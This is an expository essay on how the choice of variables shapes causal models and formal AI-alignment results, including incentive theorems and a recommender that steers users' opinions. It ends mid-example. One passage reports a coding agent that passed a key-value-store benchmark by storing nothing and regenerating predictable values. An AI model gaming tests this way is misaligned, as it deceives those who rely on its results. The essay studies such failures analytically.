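# How the Choice of Variables Shapes Formal Results in AI Alignment

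## Variables, causal models and what a formal result assumes

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial agents pursue what their designers intend. Researchers in the field have proved theorems about when an agent gains by steering a user's opinions, when it gains by tampering with its own reward signal, and when it will let people switch it off. Each theorem holds within a model, a simplified mathematical description of a situation, and each model begins with a list of variables that somebody chose. An equally careful modeller may choose a different list for the same situation, and only some of the conclusions will still hold. Identifying which ones do requires a few concepts from the theory of causal models.

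### Variables as questions about the world

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a fitness app as an example, which is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions. The app recommends a daily calorie intake, and its goal is the user's fitness. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is, which the app cannot measure, so it relies on a step count from a tracker.

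A possible world is one complete way things could go, with every footstep and snack in it. A variable is a question about the world with a fixed list of possible answers. Formally it is a function X: Ω → dom(X), where Ω is the set of possible worlds and dom(X) is the list of answers. "Was the user active today?" sends each world to *active* or *sedentary* and discards the rest, including whether the activity was a run or a swim. An encoding is the full set of variables, with their roles, that a modeller uses to describe a situation. A small encoding of the app has four variables:

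- Activity: active or sedentary.
- Steps: high or low, with 8,000 steps as the dividing line.
- Calories: a recommendation of 2,000 or 2,500.
- Fitness: 1 if the recommendation suits the user's activity, 0 if it does not.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, rule out using separate variables whose values are logically related. In their example, "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot be separate variables, because nobody can make the first false and the second true. For the same reason, the app's encoding cannot include both the high/low variable and the exact number of steps.

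### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model adds equations to the variables. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as having four parts: a set of noise variables, a set of ordinary variables, a function for each ordinary variable that computes its value from other variables and its own noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. The noise variables must be independent, and the equations must not form a loop. Researchers call the noise variables exogenous, because factors outside the model determine their values, and the ordinary variables endogenous.

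Suppose that each user is active with probability 0.5 and otherwise sedentary. Steps are high for an active user and low for a sedentary one, except that on any given day the tracker swaps the two with probability 0.1. Fitness is 1 if an active user gets 2,500 calories or a sedentary user gets 2,000, and 0 otherwise. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second variable's equation uses the first, so activity has arrows to steps and fitness, and calories have an arrow to fitness.

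An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable X from outside by replacing its equation with the constant x and leaving all the other equations unchanged. Clamping the tracker into a paint shaker is approximately do(steps = high). Seeing a high reading in ordinary use raises the probability that the user is active to 0.9, but a high reading produced by the paint shaker leaves it at 0.5, because the intervention cuts the link between activity and steps.

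Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the modeller's choice of variables is partly subjective. Once she has chosen them, however, it is a matter of fact which equations give the right results for interventions, and experiments can in principle check those equations.

Testing a causal model by experiment requires a rule for which actions count as which interventions, because an intervention is an operation on a model, while an experimenter acts in the world (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, 2025). Suppose an experimenter tests the claim that steps do not affect activity by sending the user out for a jog, and both the step count and activity go up. This could refute the claim, or the jog could count as an intervention on both variables. A natural rule is to count an action as do(steps = high) only if the rest of the system behaves as the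 model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule every model that fits the passively collected data also passes every experimental test, so no experiment can refute it. They also prove that four requirements on such rules, each reasonable on its own, together force this circular rule. Avoiding it means giving up one of the requirements, for instance by deciding in advance what kind of intervention an action may count as. Modellers who choose an encoding must therefore also choose which actions count as setting which variables, and they often leave that second choice unstated.

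### Decisions, utilities and optimal policies

The modeller turns a causal graph into a model of an agent by marking each node as a decision, a utility or a chance event. The result is called a causal influence diagram. In the app's diagram, calories are the decision, fitness is the utility, and activity and steps are chance events. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. There is an arrow to calories from steps but not from activity, so the agent knows steps but not activity when it chooses calories.

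Calories have had no equation so far because they are the decision variable. In influence diagrams and related models, as Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) describe them in *Reasoning about causality in games*, a decision variable has no probability distribution until the agent picks one. The agent does this by choosing a policy, a rule for making a decision from the information it has, possibly with some randomness. With a policy in place, the diagram and its equations become an ordinary causal model, and expected utility has a definite value. An optimal policy maximizes that value.

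The app has four deterministic policies. Two recommend the same intake whatever the step count, which gives an expected fitness of 0.5. The optimal policy recommends 2,500 after a high reading and 2,000 after a low one, which gives 0.9, and the reverse gives 0.1. "Optimal" here means best among the policies the diagram permits, which can depend only on whether the reading is "high" or "low".

### What a theorem about an agent establishes

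Theorems in this area have the form "in any model of this shape, this follows". Suppose that the app also computes an estimate of walking distance, using only the step count. Everitt and colleagues prove a graphical test for whether an agent could ever do better by observing a given variable, and the estimate fails the test. Once the app has the step count, the estimate adds nothing, whatever the equations are. (Theorems on what an agent has an incentive to control have the same form.)

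This strong result covers every set of equations that fits the graph, but not other graphs or other lists of variables. If the real estimate also draws on satellite positioning, it may well carry useful information about activity. In that case, the theorem is still true, but the conclusion about this app is wrong because the app does not have the causal structure that the theorem requires. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that someone must already know the causal relationships, but they add that the problem is milder for designed systems, where many of those relationships follow from the design.

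Computer scientists had this argument about programs decades ago. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have helped, because a proof relates a program to a model, and no theory covers the relation between the model and the world. In terms of variables, the designers' model had no variable with "the moon" as a possible value.

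*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division for software that AI agents write. It separates a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one, from a requirement gap, between the written requirements and what people want. In one example, a coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test by storing nothing and regenerating the benchmark's predictable values when they were requested. The requirements did not include keeping whatever values a client supplies, and the test environment contained only predictable ones. A sound proof would close neither gap, because it guarantees only that the program meets the written requirements in the assumed environment. The requirement gap also appears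 in pure mathematics. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind.

Proofs are still useful, because they check the step from model to conclusion. People can then focus their scrutiny on the step from world to model, which includes the choice of variables. Krentsel and colleagues themselves cite verified systems whose proofs give real guarantees. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer claimed that program verification was impossible in principle, because a proof concerns an abstract program and a computer is a physical object. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, is understandably puzzled by this claim, since the same reasoning would rule out any calculation about a bridge.

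### Ways to re-encode a situation

A re-encoding describes the same situation using different variables, or gives the same variables different roles. The app can illustrate all seven basic moves.

- Renaming values: write 1 and 0 for "high" and "low".
- Refinement, which splits a value or a variable into several: replace "high" and "low" with the exact number of steps.
- Merging, the reverse: start from separate variables for running and swimming, and combine them into "activity".
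- Change of coordinates, which computes new variables from the old ones and loses nothing: replace activity and steps with activity and "did the tracker misread?", from which anyone can work out the steps.
- Adding or dropping a variable: add the estimate of walking distance, or leave out activity.
- Changing a variable's role: treat activity as a decision that the user makes and not as a chance event.
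- Moving the boundary between agent and environment: count the code that turns raw steps into "high" or "low" as part of the app's decision-making, or as part of the world that the app faces.

Even changes of variables that look mild can disturb a causal model. After the change of coordinates above, no single variable stands for the step count, so do(steps = high) becomes an awkward instruction to make the tracker misread if the user is sedentary and read correctly if the user is active. Merging variables can make an intervention ambiguous. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, so an instruction to raise the total leaves open which kind to raise. A variable's role also limits what agents in the model can do. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) assumes that agents can intervene only on endogenous variables, so a modeller who treats a variable as exogenous noise also prevents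 agents from intervening on it. Yet *Causes and Explanations* treats the line between exogenous and endogenous as a subjective choice that depends partly on what the model is for.

The choice of variables can be subjective without being arbitrary. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, starts from the premise that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends criteria for choosing them. The difficulty for alignment theory is that there are often several reasonable ways to encode the same situation.

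### What it means for a conclusion to survive

Two encodings of the same situation are functions on the same set of possible worlds. A claim about the values of variables in the first encoding therefore picks out a set of worlds, and its translation is the claim in the second encoding, if there is one, that picks out the same set. Translating claims about policies and interventions also requires a correspondence between what people and agents can do in the two models. Exact transformations between causal models provide one under strict conditions. A conclusion survives a re-encoding if it has a translation and the translation is true, and it is invariant under a class of re-encodings if it survives all of them. A claim of invariance has to specify the class, because almost every conclusion is invariant under renaming the variables.

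Changing the variables can affect a conclusion in four ways, and dropping a single variable from the app's diagram produces three of them. If the modeller leaves out activity, they must add an arrow from steps to fitness to get the right expected fitness for each recommendation, because 2,500 calories suit the user with probability 0.9 after a high step reading and 0.1 after a low one.

Some conclusions stay true as they stand. The optimal policy still follows the step count, and it still earns 0.9.

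Other claims become false. In the original model, a tracker stuck on "high" harms the user because the app always recommends 2,500 calories, and expected fitness falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In the smaller model, expected fitness stays at 0.9, so the broken tracker looks harmless. The modeller cannot fix this within the definition of a structural causal model, because the definition requires independent noise and activity is now a source of noise that steps and fitness share. Reversing the new arrow would create a loop, since steps affect the recommendation and the recommendation affects fitness.

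Still other claims can't be stated at all in the smaller model. One example is "Measuring activity directly would raise expected fitness from 0.9 to 1", which was true in the original model. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes the choice of variables as essentially fixing the language of the discussion. Losing a claim this way is easier to miss than having it become false, because it produces no contradiction.

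A result may also stay true only after it is translated into the new variables. If the modeller records steps as an exact count instead of a category, "recommend 2,500 when steps are high" is no longer a well-formed policy, but "recommend 2,500 when the count is at least 8,000" is the same rule and still earns 0.9.

A theorem can also remain true but become uninformative when the modeller chooses different variables. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a learner with one available action and two equally likely contexts, where the action gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner predicts 0.5 in both. If the modeller treats the contexts as distinct, the prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is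 below 0. If she merges the contexts into one with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right and the same theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner's behaviour is identical in both descriptions. Jiang then proves a version that guarantees 0.5 in either case. Its assumptions refer to contexts only through the learner's own candidate predictions, averaged over data that would naturally arise. This version is invariant under a named class of changes, here all the places where a modeller might draw the boundary between agent and environment, although Jiang concedes that the general condition behind it is not fully rigorous.

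It is not always obvious whether two encodings describe the same situation. If one high reading in ten lies between 8,000 and 9,000 steps, and only 30% of those readings come from active users, a policy that uses the exact step count to recommend 2,000 calories in that band earns 0.92. The old rule still scores 0.9 but is no longer optimal. Someone has to inspect the app to find out which diagram fits it. If the app receives the exact count, the coarse diagram left out policies that the app could follow. If it receives only "high" or "low", the refined diagram includes information that the app lacks.

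## Why conclusions can change with the vocabulary

In the 1970s, while trying to work out how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, philosophers of science found that conclusions can depend on vocabulary. They wanted to make this comparison because science seems to progress through a series of theories that all turn out to be false.

### Counting a theory's errors

In 1974 Pavel Tichý suggested describing a situation with a few basic conditions and counting how many of them a theory gets wrong. Suppose three yes-or-no variables describe the weather completely, and it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. The theory "cold, rainy and windy" makes one error. The theory "cold, dry and still" makes three, so it seems to be further from the truth.

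David Miller, a former research assistant of Karl Popper, objected that the count depends on the vocabulary. Call weather Minnesotan if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and Arizonan if it is hot if and only if it is windy. Cold, dry weather is therefore Minnesotan, and so is hot, rainy weather. "Hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" distinguish the same eight kinds of weather as the original three words, because anyone who has the answers to all three can work out whether it is rainy and windy. The entry on truthlikeness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the translations:

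| | Original vocabulary | Errors | Miller's vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

This is a change of coordinates. Each theory picks out the same possible worlds as before, and both are still false. The ranking reverses because the number of errors depends on the list of variables as well as on the worlds.

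Logically, "Minnesotan" is no more artificial than "rainy", because each can be defined using "hot" and the other. Weather is Minnesotan if and only if it is "hot if and only if rainy", and it is rainy if and only if it is "hot if and only if Minnesotan". To someone raised on Miller's vocabulary, "rainy" would look like the artificial word because it would be the one defined from two familiar words.

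One reply is that some properties are natural and others are gerrymandered, and that only natural ones should count. But then people who don't know which properties are natural can no longer estimate closeness to the truth. If two theories differ only in that one predicts rain, and it rains, the successful theory ought to be closer, but in Miller's vocabulary it can be further away. Tichý instead denied that the translations mean the same thing. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one respect in the original vocabulary and in every respect in Miller's, so on this view the two vocabularies don't describe the same pair of possibilities. By that standard, classical mechanics written in terms of mass and position is a different theory from classical mechanics written in terms of mass and momentum, which is hard to accept. In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský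 argues against Miller's demand that closeness to the truth should survive translation.

Anyone who believes in natural properties needs evidence about which ones are natural. The encyclopedia entry suggests checking whether a property enters into genuine causal relations. This helps only if causal relations do not depend on the vocabulary.

### The same trick with causes

The philosopher Ned Hall applied a change of coordinates like Miller's to a causal model. In a version with people, Alice asks Betty which party she prefers, and David asks Edward. A clerk then records Betty's preference from Alice's report and Edward's from David's. Everyone prefers the Democrats. David's report causes Edward's entry in the records but does not affect Betty's.

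Suppose the modeller replaces Alice's report with a new variable, "do the two reports agree?" This loses no information, since Alice's report can be worked out from David's report and the new variable. But the equation for Betty's entry now has to use David's report. If the modeller sets David's report to "Republican" and leaves "the reports agree" unchanged, Betty's entry also changes to "Republican", so David's report has become a cause of it, a result Hall called "plainly silly".

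Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, replies that the second model is a good model of a different story. In that story, nobody talks to Betty, and Xavier talks to Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward prefer the same party. The clerk has to work out Betty's preference from Carol's information and David's report, and David's report really is a cause of Betty's entry.

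Halpern's reply seems right, and it shows how the two models differ. Changing David's report leaves Alice's report unchanged in one model and the agreement unchanged in the other. People can find out which is true by having David misreport and checking Betty's entry. Interventions can therefore show which model is right when logic cannot, provided it is clear what counts as setting a variable.

### When "set the variable" is ambiguous

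With total cholesterol it is not clear. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, consider a simplified world in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is fixed by the two together. Their invented risks are:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
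| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

A drug can set total cholesterol to medium through either high HDL or high LDL. In an imaginary population where 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, the overall risk of heart disease is about 48%. A drug that works through high HDL lowers the risk to 10%, and one that works through high LDL raises it to 80%. So do(total = medium) has no definite effect on heart disease, and the most informative correct answer is that the risk will be either 10% or 80%. A randomized trial would measure the risk only for the drug it used, so it would not reveal the problem, and a second trial with the other drug would look like a failed replication.

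The ambiguity comes from the numbers, and merging two variables does not always cause it. Spirtes and Scheines also describe a world in which the risk is 10% at a low total, 30% at a medium total and 80% at a high one, whatever the mixture. There, setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease in their example, which depends only on HDL and strikes 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. (Theories of when two causal models describe the same system turn this requirement of equal effects into a formal consistency condition.)

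A badly chosen variable can also mislead researchers who never intervene on anything. Suppose one disease depends only on HDL cholesterol and another depends only on LDL cholesterol. The diseases are unrelated in the population as a whole, but they are related among people with medium total cholesterol. Each of these people has high levels of exactly one kind, so a patient without the HDL disease probably has high LDL and is more likely to have the LDL disease. *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (Spirtes) sets out two assumptions that programs usually rely on to infer causal graphs from data. The first is that a variable, once its immediate causes are known, is independent of everything it does not affect. The second, called faithfulness, is that the only independencies are those that follow from the first. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent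 Components*, show that a program given only total cholesterol and the two diseases will infer that both diseases cause total cholesterol. Researchers would avoid this error by measuring HDL and LDL instead.

### What makes a variable a good one

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, uses cases like this to analyse when an intervention is well-defined. The analysis starts from Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y, which overrides X's usual causes, affects Y only by way of X, and is statistically independent of Y's other causes. An actual or hypothetical intervention on X is then well-defined for a particular study if it meets two conditions:

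- X has a sufficiently definite effect on Y under ideal interventions.
- Researchers can work out that effect reasonably unambiguously from the intervention they have, directly or indirectly.

The conditions distinguish two problems that can each make studies disagree. If the only problem is that an intervention isn't ideal, perhaps because a drug also affects the heart directly, researchers may be able to correct for that and keep the variable. No statistical adjustment will help if the effect is indefinite. Adjusting for HDL, for example, doesn't isolate an effect of total cholesterol, because changing the total while holding HDL fixed just means changing LDL. The usual remedy is to replace total cholesterol with HDL and LDL as separate variables.

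Other kinds of ambiguity need other remedies. Biodiversity's effect on an ecosystem's stability depends on how the species interact, but the effect may be definite enough among ecosystems with similar interactions. Race is harder because people disagree about what it is, and therefore about what changing it would involve. The statistician Paul Holland proposed a much stricter rule: only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. Dong objects that this would exclude attributes such as mass and chemical composition, which scientists routinely and successfully treat as causes. Dong also doubts that anyone will find a rigorous general definition of a well-defined intervention, and recommends asking whether a variable is suitable for a given study.

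Woodward's criteria for choosing variables are broader. They include the following:

- Interventions on the variable have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
- It is possible to change each variable independently of the others.
- People can measure and manipulate the variable in practice. Gas pressure qualifies because it is stable on the scale at which people work, unlike many other quantities that one could define from the motions of molecules.
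- The causal relations between the variables hold in a wide range of circumstances.
- There are relatively few of these relations.

Most of these criteria concern how a variable relates to the others in the model, so a variable can be good in one encoding and bad in another. The criteria can also conflict. Total cholesterol is easier to measure than its components, and coarse variables often reveal patterns that hold more widely.

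The criteria give at least a partial answer to Miller. Suppose that heat, rain and wind occur independently and that it rains 20% of the time. Hot weather is then Minnesotan 20% of the time, and cold weather is Minnesotan 80% of the time. Because Miller's variables are correlated, a causal model that uses them needs extra arrows. The original vocabulary is therefore better by Woodward's standards, but this advantage depends on the frequencies. If rain and wind each occurred half the time, Miller's variables would be independent too, and only facts about interventions could favour one vocabulary over the other.

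### Causes that come and go

Even well-defined variables leave the modeller free to add more of them, and this can change which events count as causes. Halpern studies a definition of actual causation, which is one event causing another on a particular occasion, that he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a single event, it says that X = x caused Y = y if both happened and there is a way of holding some of the other variables fixed, possibly at values they did not really have, that passes two tests:

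1. With those variables held fixed, changing X changes Y.
2. With X at its actual value, Y also keeps its actual value, even if the modeller releases some of the held variables or puts some of the remaining ones back to their actual values.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. A simple model has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws and whether the bottle shatters, which it does if either throws. The two throws have identical roles in this model. If Suzy's throw is held at "no", the bottle shatters only if Billy throws, so Billy's throw counts as a cause.

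Most people think that only Suzy's throw was a cause. Halpern gets this answer by adding one variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and another for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. Billy's throw now fails the second test. If Suzy's throw is held at "no" and "Billy's rock hits" is restored to its actual value of "no", the bottle stays intact even though Billy throws.

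Adding more variables can also turn a non-cause into a cause. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but nobody has poisoned it, and the man survives.

- If the model records only the antidote and the man's survival, he survives either way, and the antidote is not a cause.
- If the modeller adds "was there poison?", the antidote becomes a cause, because it would make the difference if there were poison.
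- If the modeller also adds "did the antidote neutralize any poison?", the antidote stops being a cause, for the same reason as Billy's throw.

Halpern proves that a verdict about causes can alternate like this forever, even when each new model is a conservative extension of the last, meaning that both give the same result for every intervention on the old variables. The verdict can still change because it depends on whether there is a suitable way of holding the other variables fixed, and adding a variable adds new ways to do it. Similarly, Miller's count of errors depends on the vocabulary because it covers the whole list of variables.

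Halpern's remedy ranks possible worlds by how normal they are and lets a test for causation use only worlds at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoned coffee is abnormal, so adding the poison variable does not make the antidote a cause. More generally, suppose that the extensions are conservative, including in how they rank worlds, and that worlds in which a new variable departs from its equation are never as normal as the actual world. Then, as variables are added, a single event can go from cause to non-cause, but never from non-cause to cause. Two events taken together can still go from non-cause to cause and back, but once they stop being a cause, they can't become one again.

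Halpern concedes that the assumption about new variables is strong, but defends it by arguing that the variables people leave out usually take their expected values, so nobody notices them. This is plausible for bottles and coffee. But the modeller also chooses how to rank worlds, and Halpern himself asks whether people would judge the bodyguard differently in a world where poisoning was common.

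### Is causation relative to a list of variables?

Woodward accepts that direct causation is relative to the choice of variables. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, X is a direct cause of Y with respect to a set of variables if some intervention on X changes Y while interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. Suzy's throw is a direct cause of the shattering in the three-variable model, but not once the model includes whether her rock hits the bottle. This seems harmless, because "direct" just means that nothing else in the model comes between the cause and the effect.

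A contributing cause is connected to its effect by a chain of direct causes, and some intervention on the cause changes the effect when the variables off that chain are held fixed. The book defined contributing causes relative to a set of variables too, and the philosopher Michael Strevens objected that this made causation depend on how people choose to represent the world. In 2008 Woodward replied that X is a contributing cause of Y, without qualification, if X would be correctly represented as one in at least one set of variables, known or unknown.

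This reply has a problem when causal paths cancel. Exercise heats the body directly and cools it by causing sweating. Suppose the two effects cancel exactly. This violates faithfulness, but it is roughly what a body must achieve to regulate its temperature. In a model with only exercise and temperature, no intervention on exercise changes temperature, so exercise is not a direct cause. According to Woodward's reply, it is still a contributing cause, because it would affect temperature in a larger model if sweating were held fixed. Someone who didn't know about sweating could therefore know that exercise affects temperature without knowing how to use exercise to change anyone's temperature. This is awkward for Woodward, whose theory is meant to connect knowing what causes things with knowing how to control them.

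It would not help to make direct causation absolute too, by reserving the term for cases where no further variable could come between cause and effect. Biologists and social scientists nearly always leave out intermediate steps, so almost every arrow in their causal graphs would be wrong. A continuous process may also have no smallest step.

If causes are what one can manipulate from outside a system, it is hard to make sense of the world as a whole having a definite causal structure. Woodward's defenders would have to assume such a structure to say that exercise does affect temperature and that the small model fails to represent this. The alternative is to accept that causal claims are relative to a boundary between a system and its surroundings. This is a much weaker claim than saying that causal variables are irreducibly subjective, because the results of interventions on the chosen variables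 are still a matter of fact. Woodward also argues that once the aim is causal explanation, which variables serve it is an objective matter.

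## What an influence diagram says an agent wants to control

Before building an agent, safety researchers want to know which parts of the world it would benefit from controlling. One test is whether the agent's expected utility would rise if it could set a variable to any value. Everitt and colleagues (2019) used this test and called a positive result an intervention incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that by this test a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could cause that. They replace it with a test that counts only what the agent can affect through the decision it actually makes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls a positive result on the new test an instrumental control incentive.

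### Utility that flows through a variable

Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who cares about test scores and decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects scores both directly and through attendance. As an invented illustration, suppose the average score is 60, plus 20 if students attend and 10 if they have a recording, and students attend only if there is no recording. The best choice is to keep the lecture offline, because the average score is then 80 instead of 70.

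Two hypothetical cases show how much of the score of 80 comes through attendance. If the lecture were online, attendance would be zero. If the lecture stayed offline but had that same attendance of zero, the score would be 60. Because 60 differs from 80, there is a control incentive on attendance.

In symbols, X(d) is the value that X would take if the decision were d. U[X(d)] is the total utility if X took that value while the agent's real decision stayed the same. This is a nested counterfactual, because one "what if" supplies the value for another. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there are some observations o that occur with positive probability and some alternative decision d such that

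E(U[X(d)] | o) ≠ E(U | o),

where both expectations assume that the agent follows the policy. The condition covers every optimal policy so that an incentive cannot depend on how the agent breaks ties. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same idea with two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on X if changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility.

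The definition uses "≠", so it counts losses as well as gains. Suppose a traveller values arriving on time at 10. A taxi costs 3 and arrives on time, while walking is free but too slow. The traveller takes the taxi and gets a utility of 7. If the taxi ride were free, as walking is, the utility would be 10, so there is a control incentive on the fare, even though the traveller doesn't take the taxi in order to pay it. A definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates for influence diagrams, is closer to the everyday idea of a purpose. Roughly, an agent intends to influence X if it would be just as happy with some other policy, provided X came out the same anyway. The traveller would be willing to walk if arriving on time were guaranteed, but not if walking meant arriving late and still paying the fare, so the traveller intends to influence the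 arrival time and not the fare. An instrumental control incentive on X therefore means that some of the decision's effect on utility passes through X, which is a weaker claim than that the agent wants to control X.

### A test that needs only the graph

Computing these expectations requires all the equations and probabilities, but the graph alone is enough if we only want to know whether an incentive is possible. Carey and colleagues prove that in a diagram with one decision, an incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forward) runs from the decision through X to a utility.

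The test is sound, meaning that it never misses an incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X would have the same value whatever the agent chose, so X(d) equals X. If no path leads from X to a utility, then changing X doesn't change utility. Either way, the two expectations are equal. The lecturer has no control incentive on how many students are ill, because the decision doesn't affect illness. The lecturer also has none on the reviews of a recent paper, because the decision doesn't affect them and they don't affect scores.

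The test is also complete, meaning that no test that uses only the graph could rule out more incentives. To prove this, Carey and colleagues take any graph with such a path and build a model in which the incentive exists. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The agent's best decision is 1, which earns a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have under decision 0, which is 0, every later variable on the path would also be 0, including the utility.

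Completeness means that if a graph contains the path for an incentive, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. The system being studied may be a different model with the same graph, so the path doesn't prove that the incentive is present, although a missing path does rule it out. Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that graphs can therefore overestimate incentives. They expected the exceptions to be rare, by analogy with a theorem by Christopher Meek that holds for almost all probability distributions. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a theorem would not distinguish a tiny incentive from a huge one, and engineers do not choose their equations at random, so exceptions may be more common in practice than the theorem would suggest.

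Even when the path is missing, the agent may change X a great deal as a side effect, because its decision can affect X even if X has no effect on utility.

### Incentives to respond

A second kind of incentive concerns what an agent reacts to. There is a response incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision in some circumstances. The policy itself stays fixed, so the agent cannot adapt to the intervention. The graph permits a response incentive when three conditions hold:

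- X affects, or is, something the agent observes.
- The decision affects a utility.
- That observation carries information about utility beyond what the agent's other observations and its decision already provide.

In the fitness app, there is a response incentive on activity, because activity changes the step count and the best recommendation depends on the step count. There is no response incentive on the estimate of walking distance.

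Carey and colleagues apply this to fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if changing the attribute, along with its effects, would not change the decision. They prove that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair exactly when there is no response incentive on the attribute. In their toy model of an insurer's accident predictor, the program's inputs include a driver's marital status and address. Race affects address, and address affects how many accidents get recorded, so the graph permits an incentive to respond to race. The graph rules out an incentive to respond to marital status, because marital status carries no information about accidents.

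### Paying a recommender for predicted clicks

The best-known example of the path test is a program that selects posts for a social media user. Its utility is the number of clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions and the opinions influence the clicks, so a path runs from the decision through opinions to utility. Carey and colleagues suggest that the incentive to influence opinions might be real because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

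The designers could do little about the influence of posts on opinions, so they changed the objective. The redesigned program earns utility for the clicks that a model predicts from the opinions the user held before the posts had any effect. The posts still influence opinions, but there is no control incentive on the new opinions because they no longer affect utility.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this achieves. Suppose the user starts out moderate, balanced posts keep them moderate, and partisan posts make them partisan.

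| Posts | Clicks from a moderate user | Clicks from a partisan user |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 2 |
| Partisan | 4 | 8 |

A program rewarded for real clicks chooses partisan posts and gets 8 clicks. It would have got 4 if the user had stayed moderate, so half of its utility comes from changing the user's opinions. A program rewarded for predicted clicks assumes the user stays moderate, and expects 3 clicks from balanced posts and 4 from partisan ones. It has no incentive to change the user's opinions, but it still chooses partisan posts, which make the user partisan. Removing an incentive may not change a program's choice if there are other reasons for it. Here, partisan posts get more clicks even from a moderate user. If a moderate user clicked on only two partisan posts, the redesign would have switched the program to balanced ones.

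The result also depends on how engineers train the click model. If they use long sessions, in which partisan posts had time to change users' opinions, the model may predict 8 clicks for partisan posts even from a user who starts out moderate. This user's new opinions still have no arrow to the predicted clicks, so the theorem still rules out an incentive to control them, yet the program's payoffs are the same as in the original design. Carey and colleagues anticipated this problem and required predictions that leave out the effect of changed opinions. Engineers might get such predictions from a model that treats posts as independent, or from data in which each user saw only one post. Carey and colleagues also warn more generally that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if some variables act as proxies for others.

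Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, examine this redesign and find a counterexample. A single arrow in the diagram may stand for a chain of effects, and a variable inside the chain may have a control incentive of its own. If that variable is correlated with the user's opinions, a program that steers it may steer the opinions as well. (Later work reinterpreted the recommender by asking which parts of the system count as the agent.)

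### One button, two encodings

The switch to predicted clicks changed the recommender itself. An incentive can also appear when nothing changes except the description.

Suppose an agent decides whether to press a button, and a coin then lands heads with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does. Let D be 1 if the agent presses and 0 otherwise, let H be 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and let the agent's utility be U = D + 2H. Pressing gives an expected utility of 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and not pressing gives 1.8. The graph's only arrows go from D to U and from H to U. No directed path leads from D to H, so there is no control incentive on H.

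We can replace H with A = D xor H, which is 1 if there was a press or heads, but not both. This is a change of coordinates, since H = D xor A.

| D | H | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In the new encoding, the coin becomes the random noise in the equation for A, and the utility is U = D + 2(A xor D). This is a valid structural causal model with independent noise and no loops. Its graph has arrows from D to A, A to U and D to U, so the path test no longer rules out an incentive on A.

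The definition confirms that there is one. The agent observes nothing, so o drops out of the formula, and the only optimal policy is to press. If the agent had not pressed, A would have been equal to H. Keep D at 1 and give A that value:

- With probability 0.9 the coin lands heads, so A is 1. Then A xor D is 0, and the utility is 1.
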